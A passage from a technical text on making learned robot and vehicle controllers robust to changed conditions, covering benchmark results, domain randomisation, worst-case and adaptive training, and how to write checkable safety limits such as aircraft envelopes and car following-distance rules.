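*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. Its October 2025 results for ten models were poor. The success rate of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Changed lighting lowered it by only 15 points.

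The group then assembled a fixed benchmark of 10,030 variants, which makes it possible to track progress. The table compares the best of the existing models they tested with two results from October 2026, one from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and one from Lai and colleagues.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | New starting pose | Changed lighting | All 10,030 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
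| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| E0.5 (October 2026) | 98.9% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 98.5% | 88.8% |

The standard scores hardly changed in that year, while success from a new starting pose rose from 32% to 84%. This comparison is fair only if no model was trained on the perturbed tasks. Ma and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both tested models trained on standard LIBERO, without further training, and Lai and colleagues also did not artificially vary the training images. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT among the models trained only on the standard tasks. The improvement therefore reflects better generalisation to these changes.

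Fei and colleagues also trained a model on more than 20,000 perturbed recordings, and it scored 79.5%, almost exactly ABot-M0's total. The same check distinguishes the two scores, because this model was tested on kinds of change that were in its training data. The two models' results also differ across kinds of change. The model trained on perturbed recordings scored 92.8% with a moved camera but only 30.3% from new starting poses.

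Whether a model has seen a change can be a matter of degree. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (November 2026) report 94.6% on the benchmark. They first trained their model on about 9,800 hours of recordings from several kinds of real and simulated robots. They didn't tailor the recordings to the benchmark, but an unfamiliar camera angle probably differs less from what such a model was trained on than it would for a model trained only on LIBERO.

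Newer models are not always more robust. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% success for a November model, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. The November model's success fell from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest. These levels are of little use for setting an operating range, because Fei and colleagues defined them by how often four existing models succeeded, so level 5 does not correspond to a number of centimetres or degrees.

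High scores also depend on which changes a benchmark contains. The model that scored 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus scored 55.4% on LIBERO-PRO, another robustness benchmark with the same base tasks. Lai and colleagues report that it scored 23% in LIBERO-PRO's category for changed positions.

### Changes that the tests leave out

Five of the seven factors in LIBERO-Plus change what the controller observes, and the other two place the arm or the objects somewhere unfamiliar. None alters friction, mass, delay or motor strength, so the dynamics stay as they were in training. A score of 89% is therefore good evidence about robustness to changes in cameras and starting poses, but almost no evidence about the failure in the one-gain loop. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. *RobustVLA* found that models built to resist visual disturbances gained no robustness to other kinds.

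LIBERO-MOR comes closer, with delayed, dropped and noisy actions as well as altered friction and mass. But these make up only four of its 22 perturbations, and none of them scales the strength of the actions, which is b in the one-gain loop. *LIBERO-RIG* points out that earlier benchmarks leave out this scaling, along with changes to the control rate, the calibration between camera and arm, and the gripper. It tests nine models in 881,500 episodes and reports each model's results separately for every kind of hardware change.

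Convenience probably explains part of the gap. A simulator can easily blur an image or repaint a wall, but to simulate a worn gripper pad or a dragging cable, someone has to build and check a physical model. Engineers can guard against this by listing the changes to test from maintenance records and incident reports before looking at what the simulator offers. If they cannot simulate a change, they should test it on the real machine or report it as untested.

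A steady score may also mean that the controller ignores the input being tested. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 79.5% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with reworded instructions. Fei and colleagues then gave it no instruction, and its success hardly changed on one of the four task groups. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A test of any input should include a case where changing the input changes the correct behaviour.

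The test software can introduce errors. *ELMO* (2026) warns that the instruction field in LIBERO-Plus can contain text from the name of the file that defines the variant, such as a camera identifier. Unless the tester removes this text, a test meant to change only the camera also changes the instruction.

Finally, testing one factor at a time doesn't show how factors combine. If two changes acted independently, one that leaves 60% of successes and one that leaves 50% would together leave 30%, the product of the two. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and it consistently did worse than this rule predicts. Changes that share a cause, such as rain, therefore need to be tested together.

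## Training a controller for a range of dynamics

Once engineers know from a stress test which changes a controller cannot tolerate, they can train it on those changes. In the one-gain example, suppose they know from their records that b can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2. Training at b = 1 led to k = 1, which is unstable at the top of this range. The engineers now need a single k for the whole range, and the best choice depends on whether they care more about average or worst-case performance.

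### Good performance on average

Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training. At the start of each simulated run, the software draws values for mass, friction, delay and so on from ranges that an engineer has set. The controller doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across them. *Physical AI* writes the aim as

max over θ of E[J(θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

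Here θ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters, ξ for one draw of the simulator's settings, p for the distribution of ξ, and J for the expected return in the simulator with settings ξ.

If the reward in the one-gain loop is minus the squared error after one step, the best gain is the mean of b divided by the mean of b². When every b between 0.5 and 2.2 is equally likely, this gain is 0.65. At b = 2.2, the error then shrinks by more than half at each step instead of growing by 20%.

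The method has worked well on real machines. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Peng and colleagues trained a controller in 2018 with varied mass, friction, damping and delay, and it then pushed objects on a real robot without further training. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two controllers for a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum, one trained with fixed settings and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test runs with varied settings, the controller trained on varied settings averaged a reward of 643, against 440 for the other. It had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428.

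Training on varied conditions also helped with the larger change from asphalt to ice. In tests by Gu and colleagues, controllers trained on both surfaces covered 83% of the icy lap with one kind of car model and 59% with the other. Controllers trained on asphalt alone covered 40% and 19% with the same two kinds of model.

In the clinic with 96 patients at b = 1 and four at b = 2.2, however, the same formula gives a gain of 0.91, and the factor for the sensitive patients is −0.999. Their deviation changes sign at every step and takes about 500 steps to halve. *Physical AI* warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never draws values near it. If each training run is long and the reward counts the squared error throughout, the slow oscillation lowers the reward considerably, the best gain falls to about 0.77, and the factor for those four patients improves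 to −0.70.

Existing theory provides little assurance about how much performance a controller trained on randomised dynamics will lose on the real machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds on this loss assume a finite number of actions, whereas motor torques and steering angles are continuous.

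### The best worst case

A Markov decision process is the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with an uncertainty set U, which contains every version of the dynamics that the designer considers possible. The controller should do as well as it can under the least favourable member:

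max over θ of [min over ξ in U of J(θ; ξ)]

Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve this problem one step at a time. The value V of a state x satisfies

V(x) = max over u of [r(x, u) + γ · min over P in U(x, u) of E_P V(x′)]

where r is the reward, x′ is the next state and P is a candidate distribution for it. The method needs U to be separate for each state and action, as if an opponent could pick new dynamics at every step. That adds pessimism, because a robot's mass doesn't change from one step to the next. It also means that past observations have no value, since the dynamics just observed say nothing about the next choice.

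For the one-gain loop, the worst case needs only a short calculation. The factor 1 − bk falls steadily as b rises, so its largest size occurs at one end of the range. Raising k improves the factor at b = 0.5 and worsens it at b = 2.2. The best compromise makes the two equal in size:

1 − 0.5k = 2.2k − 1, so k = 2/(0.5 + 2.2) ≈ 0.74

The worst factor is then 0.63 instead of 1.2. But correction is slower at b = 1, where 26% of the error remains after one step, whereas k = 1 would have left none.

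| How training treats b | Gain | Factor at b = 0.5 | Factor at b = 1 | Factor at b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Average, 96% at 1 and 4% at 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.999 |
| Average, every value equally likely | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Worst case | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.26 | −0.63 |

The worst-case gain doesn't depend on how common each b is, so it suits a limit that must hold for every patient. It also keeps the system stable for b up to 2.7, the sum of the two ends of the range. The patient with b = 2.5, who is outside that range, would still recover, though the deviation would shrink by only 15% a step.

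A robot has too many states for an exact worst-case calculation, so adversarial training approximates the worst case with a second learner, whose reward is the controller's loss. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues let such an adversary apply forces to simulated robots while the controller learned to resist them. The two learners train in turn, and they don't always settle. In the one-gain loop, an adversary facing k = 1 picks b = 2.2. The controller's best reply is k = 0.45, and the adversary's best reply to that is b = 0.5. The controller then moves to k = 2, and the adversary goes back to b = 2.2. If each side always plays its best reply, training alternates between k = 0.45 and k = 2 and never reaches 0.74. Practical versions therefore change each learner a little at a time. Even then, any weakness that the adversary misses remains in the controller.

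### Estimating the dynamics in use

Fixed gains have to compromise because the best action for a given error depends on b. Han and Feng (2026) state the general result in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. Suppose that, in the same state, one action is better by δ in one environment and a different action is better by δ in another. A controller that can't distinguish the environments must lose at least δ/2 in one of them, however much data it trains on.

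Recent history can distinguish them. In the one-gain loop, a single step reveals b:

b = (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/uₜ

A controller could start with the cautious gain of 0.74, calculate b from the first step, and remove the remaining error with a gain of 1/b. Neural controllers do something similar without the explicit formula. A recurrent network, or a separate encoder, condenses recent observations and actions into a few numbers that influence the next action.

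One weakness of the estimate is that disturbances distort it more when corrections are small. If a gust moves the car by 5 cm, the estimate of b shifts by 0.05/u, where u is the correction in the units that give b = 1. The error is 0.1 after a correction of half a metre but 1 after a correction of 5 cm. A loop that is working well makes only small corrections, so it produces poor information about b.

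The second weakness is sudden change. After settling on b = 0.5, the controller uses a gain of 2. If b then jumps to 2.2, the next step multiplies the error by −3.4, so 10 cm becomes 34 cm on the other side of the lane. The fixed gain of 0.74 would have left 6 cm. Capping the gain at 0.9 prevents the error from growing for any b within the range, whatever the estimate of b, but gives up much of the advantage when b is small.

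Han and Feng build some caution into the controller itself. Its encoder estimates the environment from observed transitions, and a second setting determines how heavily the controller weighs bad outcomes. That weight starts high and falls as the estimate improves. Without this extra caution, they bound the expected safety cost by

J_c ≤ d + L·ε(N)

where d is the cost limit used in training, ε(N) is the error in the estimate after N observed transitions, and L measures how strongly that error affects the cost. The second term is largest at the start, when the controller has seen least of its new environment.

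They compared five controllers on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot drives to a goal past hazards. In the second, an automated car follows other traffic. The tests used 64 new environments that differed from the training ones to varying degrees.

| Controller | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Driving: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in one environment | 91 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
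| Domain randomisation | 83 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Pessimistic estimate of cost | 43 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Estimates the environment, starts cautious | 50 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

All five had kept within the navigation limit on average during training. In the new environments, only the last one kept within the limits on both tasks. Domain randomisation brought the driving cost close to its limit but did not make navigation safer. The row for adversarial training is weak evidence about changed dynamics, because that adversary altered the controller's observations.

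When Han and Feng removed the cautious start from their controller, its cost started above the limit and fell as it gathered observations. Their theory assumes that the new environment stays fixed and lies within the range used for training. They leave for future work the sudden move from dry to icy road, the case that produced the factor of −3.4.

Explicit memory isn't always necessary. Gu and colleagues' controllers worked without it because the car's current motion already shows a skid. Memory helps most when the current observation doesn't show the change, such as a heavier load that the robot hasn't yet tried to lift.

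### An adaptive layer under the learned controller

L1-DRAC, by Gahlawat and colleagues, adds a conventional controller beneath the unchanged learned one. A predictor uses the known model to calculate how the state should change. An adaptation law compares this prediction with the measured state at short intervals and converts the difference into an estimate of the unknown force. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate, and the conventional controller subtracts the smoothed estimate from the learned controller's action.

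Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the car 20 cm sideways in each step, and the learned controller has a gain of 1 and b = 1. Without the layer, the car would stay 20 cm off centre. The layer measures a constant 20 cm error between the car's position and the model's prediction. If its filter closes half the remaining gap between its estimate and this error at each step, the car's offset falls to 10 cm, then 5 cm, then 2.5 cm.

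The guarantee is that the probability distribution of the real system's state always stays within a distance ρ of the distribution that the known model gives. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Engineers can calculate ρ before the system runs, without data from the changed system. They then choose a filter that responds fast enough, and a sampling interval short enough, to achieve this bound.

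The theory makes strong assumptions. The known model must be contracting, meaning that two copies started in different states converge at a known minimum rate. The layer must measure the full state. Engineers must know limits on how quickly the unknown forces can grow with the state, and any part of those forces that the actuators cannot oppose must be weak compared with the rate of contraction.

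The theorem also assumes that the effect of an action is known, so it covers the crosswind but not an unknown b, the change that made the one-gain loop unstable. Its guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the chance of breaking a safety limit at some point in a long run can be much higher than the chance at any one moment.

Distributionally robust imitation learning puts this layer under a controller that learned from an expert. Gahlawat and colleagues split the expected distance between the expert's path and the real system's path into two parts:

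total gap ≤ ρ_imitation + ρ_uncertainty

The first part comes from imperfect copying. To reduce it, the network learns to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives, which describe how the action would change if the state were slightly different. Ordinary recordings lack this information, which is why sideways errors can grow in Simchowitz and colleagues' example. Derivatives are easy to obtain if the expert is a program but hard if it is a person. With n recordings, the first part shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

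The adaptive layer limits the second part, which doesn't depend on n because the layer needs no training. The combined proof holds only if the system is contracting under the expert's control and the expert and the network are smooth to a known degree. The comparison is only with expert runs from the recorded starting states.

The evidence so far is a simulation with four state variables, 20 expert recordings and 100 test runs. Unknown forces destabilised the system when the imitation controller ran alone, but adding the adaptive layer kept the gap bounded. The simulated forces stayed within the growth limits the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when forces exceed them.

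A simpler kind of layering has worked on a real aircraft. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that sets a quadrotor's total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional flight controller below it turns into motor commands. Training varied the starting positions, goals and obstacles but not the dynamics. Without further training, the real quadrotor reached all 12 goals on a course around four cylindrical obstacles, and 11 of the 12 legs were collision-free. On the other leg, it went up to 8 cm inside an obstacle's boundary.

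Intrusions had already occurred in a more detailed simulator, where the deepest in 100 flights was 9.7 cm. The lower controller probably compensates for much of the difference between simulator and aircraft, although Tan and colleagues didn't test the system without it. They relied on motion capture for the aircraft's position, and didn't test the aircraft with an added payload or a weakened motor.

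### How wide the range should be

All these methods start from a range, a set or a growth limit that somebody chose, and a change that nobody thought of may lie outside it. Choosing a very wide range looks like the safe answer, but it makes the controller timid. For the one-gain loop, the best possible worst-case factor is

(b_max − b_min)/(b_max + b_min)

which approaches 1, meaning no correction at all, as the ratio between the two ends grows. If the range runs from 0.5 to 5, the minimax gain falls to 0.36. At b = 1, an error then takes 11 steps to fall below 1% of its original size, compared with four steps for the range up to 2.2 and one step for a controller trained at b = 1. If b could have either sign, no fixed gain would work.

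Practitioners also report overcautious controllers. *Physical AI* says that overly broad training ranges produce cautious controllers without fixing the failures seen in use. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic movements, varied masses only slightly because too much variation can make controllers overcautious or aggressive. In Han and Feng's navigation task, the controller trained with a pessimistic estimate of cost sometimes avoided hazards by stopping.

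Training on a somewhat wider range than the test range can still help. *AffordSim* (2026) trained robot arms in simulation to put a banana on a plate, then tested them on a real arm with the objects placed inside a 10 cm window. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 30% of attempts when the training window was also 10 cm, 50% when it was 20 cm, and 40% when it was 30 cm. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from ten attempts and the wider windows came with more demonstrations. It also concerns object positions rather than dynamics.

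Widening the range can't add a kind of change that the simulator doesn't model. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulator's mass, friction or motor settings has the same effect as adding a torque at each joint. Randomisation can therefore produce only the torques that the simulator's equations allow, and simplified motor models leave out effects such as the uneven pull of a motor's magnets.

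Their alternative generates the extra torque with a small neural network that has new random weights in each training run. The torque depends on the robot's state in ways that no listed parameter could reproduce. Controllers trained this way performed better in unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and on a 180 cm tall humanoid robot. An engineer still has to choose the largest torque the network may add.

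Adaptation does more to reduce timidity than to handle unforeseen changes. If recent history fixes b to within 10%, the worst factor is only 0.1, however wide the original range was. An engineer can then train over a wide range, and the controller will be timid mainly in the first few steps. But an encoder trained only on b between 0.5 and 2.2 can't be relied on to give a sensible estimate at b = 5. Calibration also narrows the range, but before the system goes into use. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, a method that adjusts the distribution of simulator settings until simulated runs match real ones.

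In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a controller for conditions outside the original range. They adapt a learned model of the dynamics to the conditions the robot meets, and train the controller with that model. Their tests on two-legged walking included a payload of 80% of the robot's weight and a floor covered in oil. This kind of adaptation needs data from the new conditions, so the robot has to walk on the oil with an unadapted controller until it has collected enough.

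## Writing safety limits that people can check

A controller may meet conditions outside its training range, however wide that range is, so it also needs a safety envelope. A usable limit has five parts: a hazard, a measurable quantity, a value with a unit, the assumption about the dynamics that justifies the value, and the action to take as the system approaches the limit.

### From hazard to limit

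In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) carried out the early steps of the analysis for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. They first listed the losses that nobody involved would accept, such as an injury, a damaged aircraft or entry into prohibited airspace, and then six hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard is coming too close to another aircraft or to the ground, and the matching requirement is to keep a minimum separation.

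Nobody can check that requirement until it has a number, and the group put numbers on several related conditions. When the two aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. Within 500 feet, its nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. These are soft limits. They guide the network's training and a safety pilot watches them, but no software enforces them. Hobbs and colleagues made them soft because in many such cases the risk grows with time. For example, crossing the leader's jet wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can cause a loss of control.

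Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe limits that software did enforce, in flights of a modified F-16 called the X-62A in September 2024. Their altitude floor makes a complete entry:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft descends towards the ground |
| Quantity | Altitude in feet |
| Limit | At least 18,700 ft |
| Assumption about the dynamics | The aircraft flies exactly where its nose points, its g-load follows commands after a fixed lag, and there is no wind |
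| Action near the limit | Blend the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre that holds altitude, and give the backup full control at the edge of the safe set |

The assumption determines how early the action must begin. If the speed V is constant and the g-load N builds up at once, their equations imply that levelling out of a dive at angle θ costs an altitude of

(V²/g) · ln((N − cos θ)/(N − 1))

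At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 580 feet in a 4 g pull-up, so it must start the pull-up by 19,300 feet to stay above a floor of 18,700 feet. If it can manage only 2 g, perhaps because it carries a heavy load, it loses about 1,680 feet and must start by 20,400 feet. The floor is the same in both cases, so an engineer who had written down only the floor would have no reason to revisit the entry when the load changed.

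The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above the floor and below a matching ceiling, but it broke a separate limit of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. The team had enforced this limit by capping the commanded g-load. In their model, the actual g-load approaches the command without overshooting, so the cap should have been enough. Because that assumption is written down, engineers can see what to correct. They can model the response in more detail or cap the command somewhat below 4 g.

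### Two hundred thresholds on the X-62A

A human flew those tests, but machine-learning agents had been flying the same aircraft since December 2022, within a list of safety limits. The Air Current reports that the list has over 200 entries, and that engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they fitted the aircraft with computers for machine learning. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what the trips may monitor, including g-load, airspeed, roll rate and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The limits are tighter than those of the F-16 itself, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

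The first flights used simulated opponents. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, mentions some differences from the results in simulation. By September 2023 the agents were dogfighting a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during a dogfight.

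The flights showed that a fixed envelope lets engineers change a learned controller quickly. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Aerospace America, the team often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but told The Air Current that no test carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

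The programme's manager withheld the flights' results as classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents fought or whether the limits held them back. They also can't tell from the safety pilots' record how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent, because a trip doesn't need the pilot to press anything.

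A long list can also miss a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues' examples all describe the aircraft's own condition, and none covers its distance to another aircraft. In their planned test, a separate filter would prevent collisions. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes a similar gap in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

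Later tests were more realistic. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents have since flown 27 intercepts using a real infrared sensor. Other agents have practised evading missiles, and *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) notes that test pilots could still disengage them. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, again with a human supervising. The evidence therefore covers only envelopes with a trained person as the fallback controller. An insulin pump working overnight has no such person, so its entry needs an automatic action that is safe without human intervention.

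### A following distance for cars

Fixed thresholds are crude when the danger depends on several quantities. A 60-metre gap between cars is ample in a town but may be too short on a motorway. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, calculates the required gap from the cars' speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles driven. Showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would start again after any change to the planning software.

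Their rules also cover cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, but the best known is the one against hitting the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. There are four parameters:

- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time.
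- b_min is the braking it guarantees afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking it assumes the front car will do.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to reproduce the result for motion along the lane.

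The parameter values matter a great deal. In an illustrative example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Change to the values | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79 m |
| Rear car guarantees 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 84 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 159 m |
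| Wet road halves both braking rates | 175 m |

A manufacturer and a regulator can agree on the formula but choose values that give following distances 100 metres apart. Tests on the rear car can settle some of these values, such as its response time and braking. They can't settle b_max, because someone has to decide how rare a hard stop must be before the driver behind may ignore it. A high value covers more cases but makes the car so defensive that it obstructs traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is a social one.

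The proof also assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at its guaranteed minimum of 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at the assumed maximum of 4 m/s². With no response time, the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres. Yet a car following at 10 metres would hit the one in front after about 1.4 seconds. The formula compares only the cars' stopping points, but these two collide while both are still moving. This could happen to a robotic car with excellent brakes behind a lorry if its engineers set b_max to suit lorries.

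### Envelopes with their assumptions inside the proof

Differential dynamic logic makes such conditions harder to miss, because the statement that engineers prove has to contain them. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the logic with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The statement has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

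which means that if the system starts in a state satisfying Init, and the controller and the physical world then take turns any number of times, Safe always holds. For the train, with position x and speed v, the parts are:

- **Init:** the train can still stop in time, so x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, and A, B and T are all positive.
- **Ctrl:** the train may always brake at rate B. It may accelerate at rate A only if x + v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2B) ≤ e.
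- **Plant:** position changes at rate v and speed at the chosen rate, for at most T seconds before the controller acts again. The train never rolls backwards.
- **Safe:** x ≤ e.

The test for accelerating contains the same three stopping terms as the car formula, with the control interval T in place of the response time. Ctrl is a control envelope because it defines which actions are allowed without choosing among them. A neural network can learn to choose among these actions for speed or comfort, and a monitor derived from Ctrl overrides the network when it commands acceleration too close to e.

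At 30 metres per second, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train may accelerate only if at least 495 metres remain. If wet rails reduce its braking to 0.8 m/s², a train that accelerates at exactly that distance overruns the stopping point by 116 metres. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a train that can brake at 1 m/s². A computer can check every step of the proof. People still have to check whether Plant describes the real machine and whether Safe excludes the hazard, but both are only a line or two long.

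Engineers can automate part of the first check. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a tool that turns the model into tests comparing the machine's measured behaviour with the proof's assumptions while the machine runs. Feng and colleagues go further by letting the envelope loosen as the train measures its brakes.

### Limiting conditions instead of actions

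An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which people may use a system. It might restrict a driverless car to certain streets, speeds or weather. In the flight plan from Hobbs and colleagues' study, the network may fly only by day, in clear weather, inside a set altitude band and with no other traffic nearby apart from a camera aircraft. If other traffic comes close, the safety pilot flies until it has moved away. For any other exception, the human pilots take over and end the test.

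Such a domain states the conditions that the other limits assume. For example, a document that sets a following distance based on dry-road braking must also include "dry roads only". The domain is easy to read, but someone or something has to notice when the system leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or ground crew will notice. A driverless car needs a sensor for each condition, and listing a condition that no sensor can detect gives no protection during the journey.

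A car also needs time to respond when conditions move outside the domain. If a shower begins while the car is following at the dry-road gap of 103 metres, the wet-road formula requires 175 metres, so the car is 72 metres too close without having made a mistake. The fallback must therefore work outside the domain, at least for long enough to slow the car down. A more cautious rule would switch to the wet-road values as soon as rain is likely.

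### What each form gains and loses

Thresholds and distance rules apply at a single moment. Temporal logic can also express order and duration, using operators such as G for "always" and F for "at some point". Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time windows. For example,

G(gap < 60 → F[0,10] gap ≥ 60)

requires that whenever the gap is below 60 metres, it reaches 60 again at some point within the next 10 seconds. The formula looks like a ban on prolonged tailgating, but a car can satisfy it by touching 60 metres for an instant every 10 seconds and tailgating the rest of the time.

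Tools for writing such formulas are improving. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes tools that translate structured or ordinary English into formulas, some using language models, and others that learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. With the method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and the program discards every candidate formula that disagrees with the labels. But someone still has to judge whether the resulting formula prevents the harm.

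| Form | Example | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of thresholds | Altitude of at least 18,700 ft | Anyone who understands the hazard | Treats each quantity separately |
| Distance rule | The RSS gap | Anyone comfortable with school physics, once the values are agreed | Assumes how others behave |
| Temporal logic | The tailgating formula | Specialists, who also make mistakes | Easy to misread |
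| Proved program condition | The train's test for accelerating | A computer for the proof, an engineer for the model | Needs usable equations |
| Decision tree | Wet road: 175 m; dry road: 103 m | Almost anyone, if the tree is small | Jumps abruptly, and grows quickly |
| Learned safety score | Predicted risk below 0.3 | Nobody line by line; testers can measure its errors | Can fail on unfamiliar cases without warning |

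Simple limits are readable because they leave things out, which also makes them crude. A permanent 175-metre gap would be easy to check, but most of it would be unnecessary on a dry day. A learned score could account for tyre wear, slope and load together and allow a shorter gap whenever that is safe, but no reviewer could inspect it to find the combination for which it is wrong.

Many reinforcement learning systems include a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out. Mitsch discusses comparing its predictions with a proved envelope. When the two disagree, either the predictions are too optimistic or the envelope is too restrictive, and working out which is still a research problem. Until it is solved, a sensible arrangement is to let the critic's predictions tighten a readable limit but never loosen it, so that a wrong prediction usually reduces performance rather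 than safety.

### Does readability make a system safer?

The best direct evidence suggests that people are poor at checking safety limits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 adults to check temporal-logic limits for a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 cases and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the limits would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the limits allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Participants averaged 45% correct. Half of the study's 60 cases were valid, so approving every case without reading it would have scored about 50%.

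Participants usually recognised valid limits, but when the limits allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Familiarity with formal logic helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

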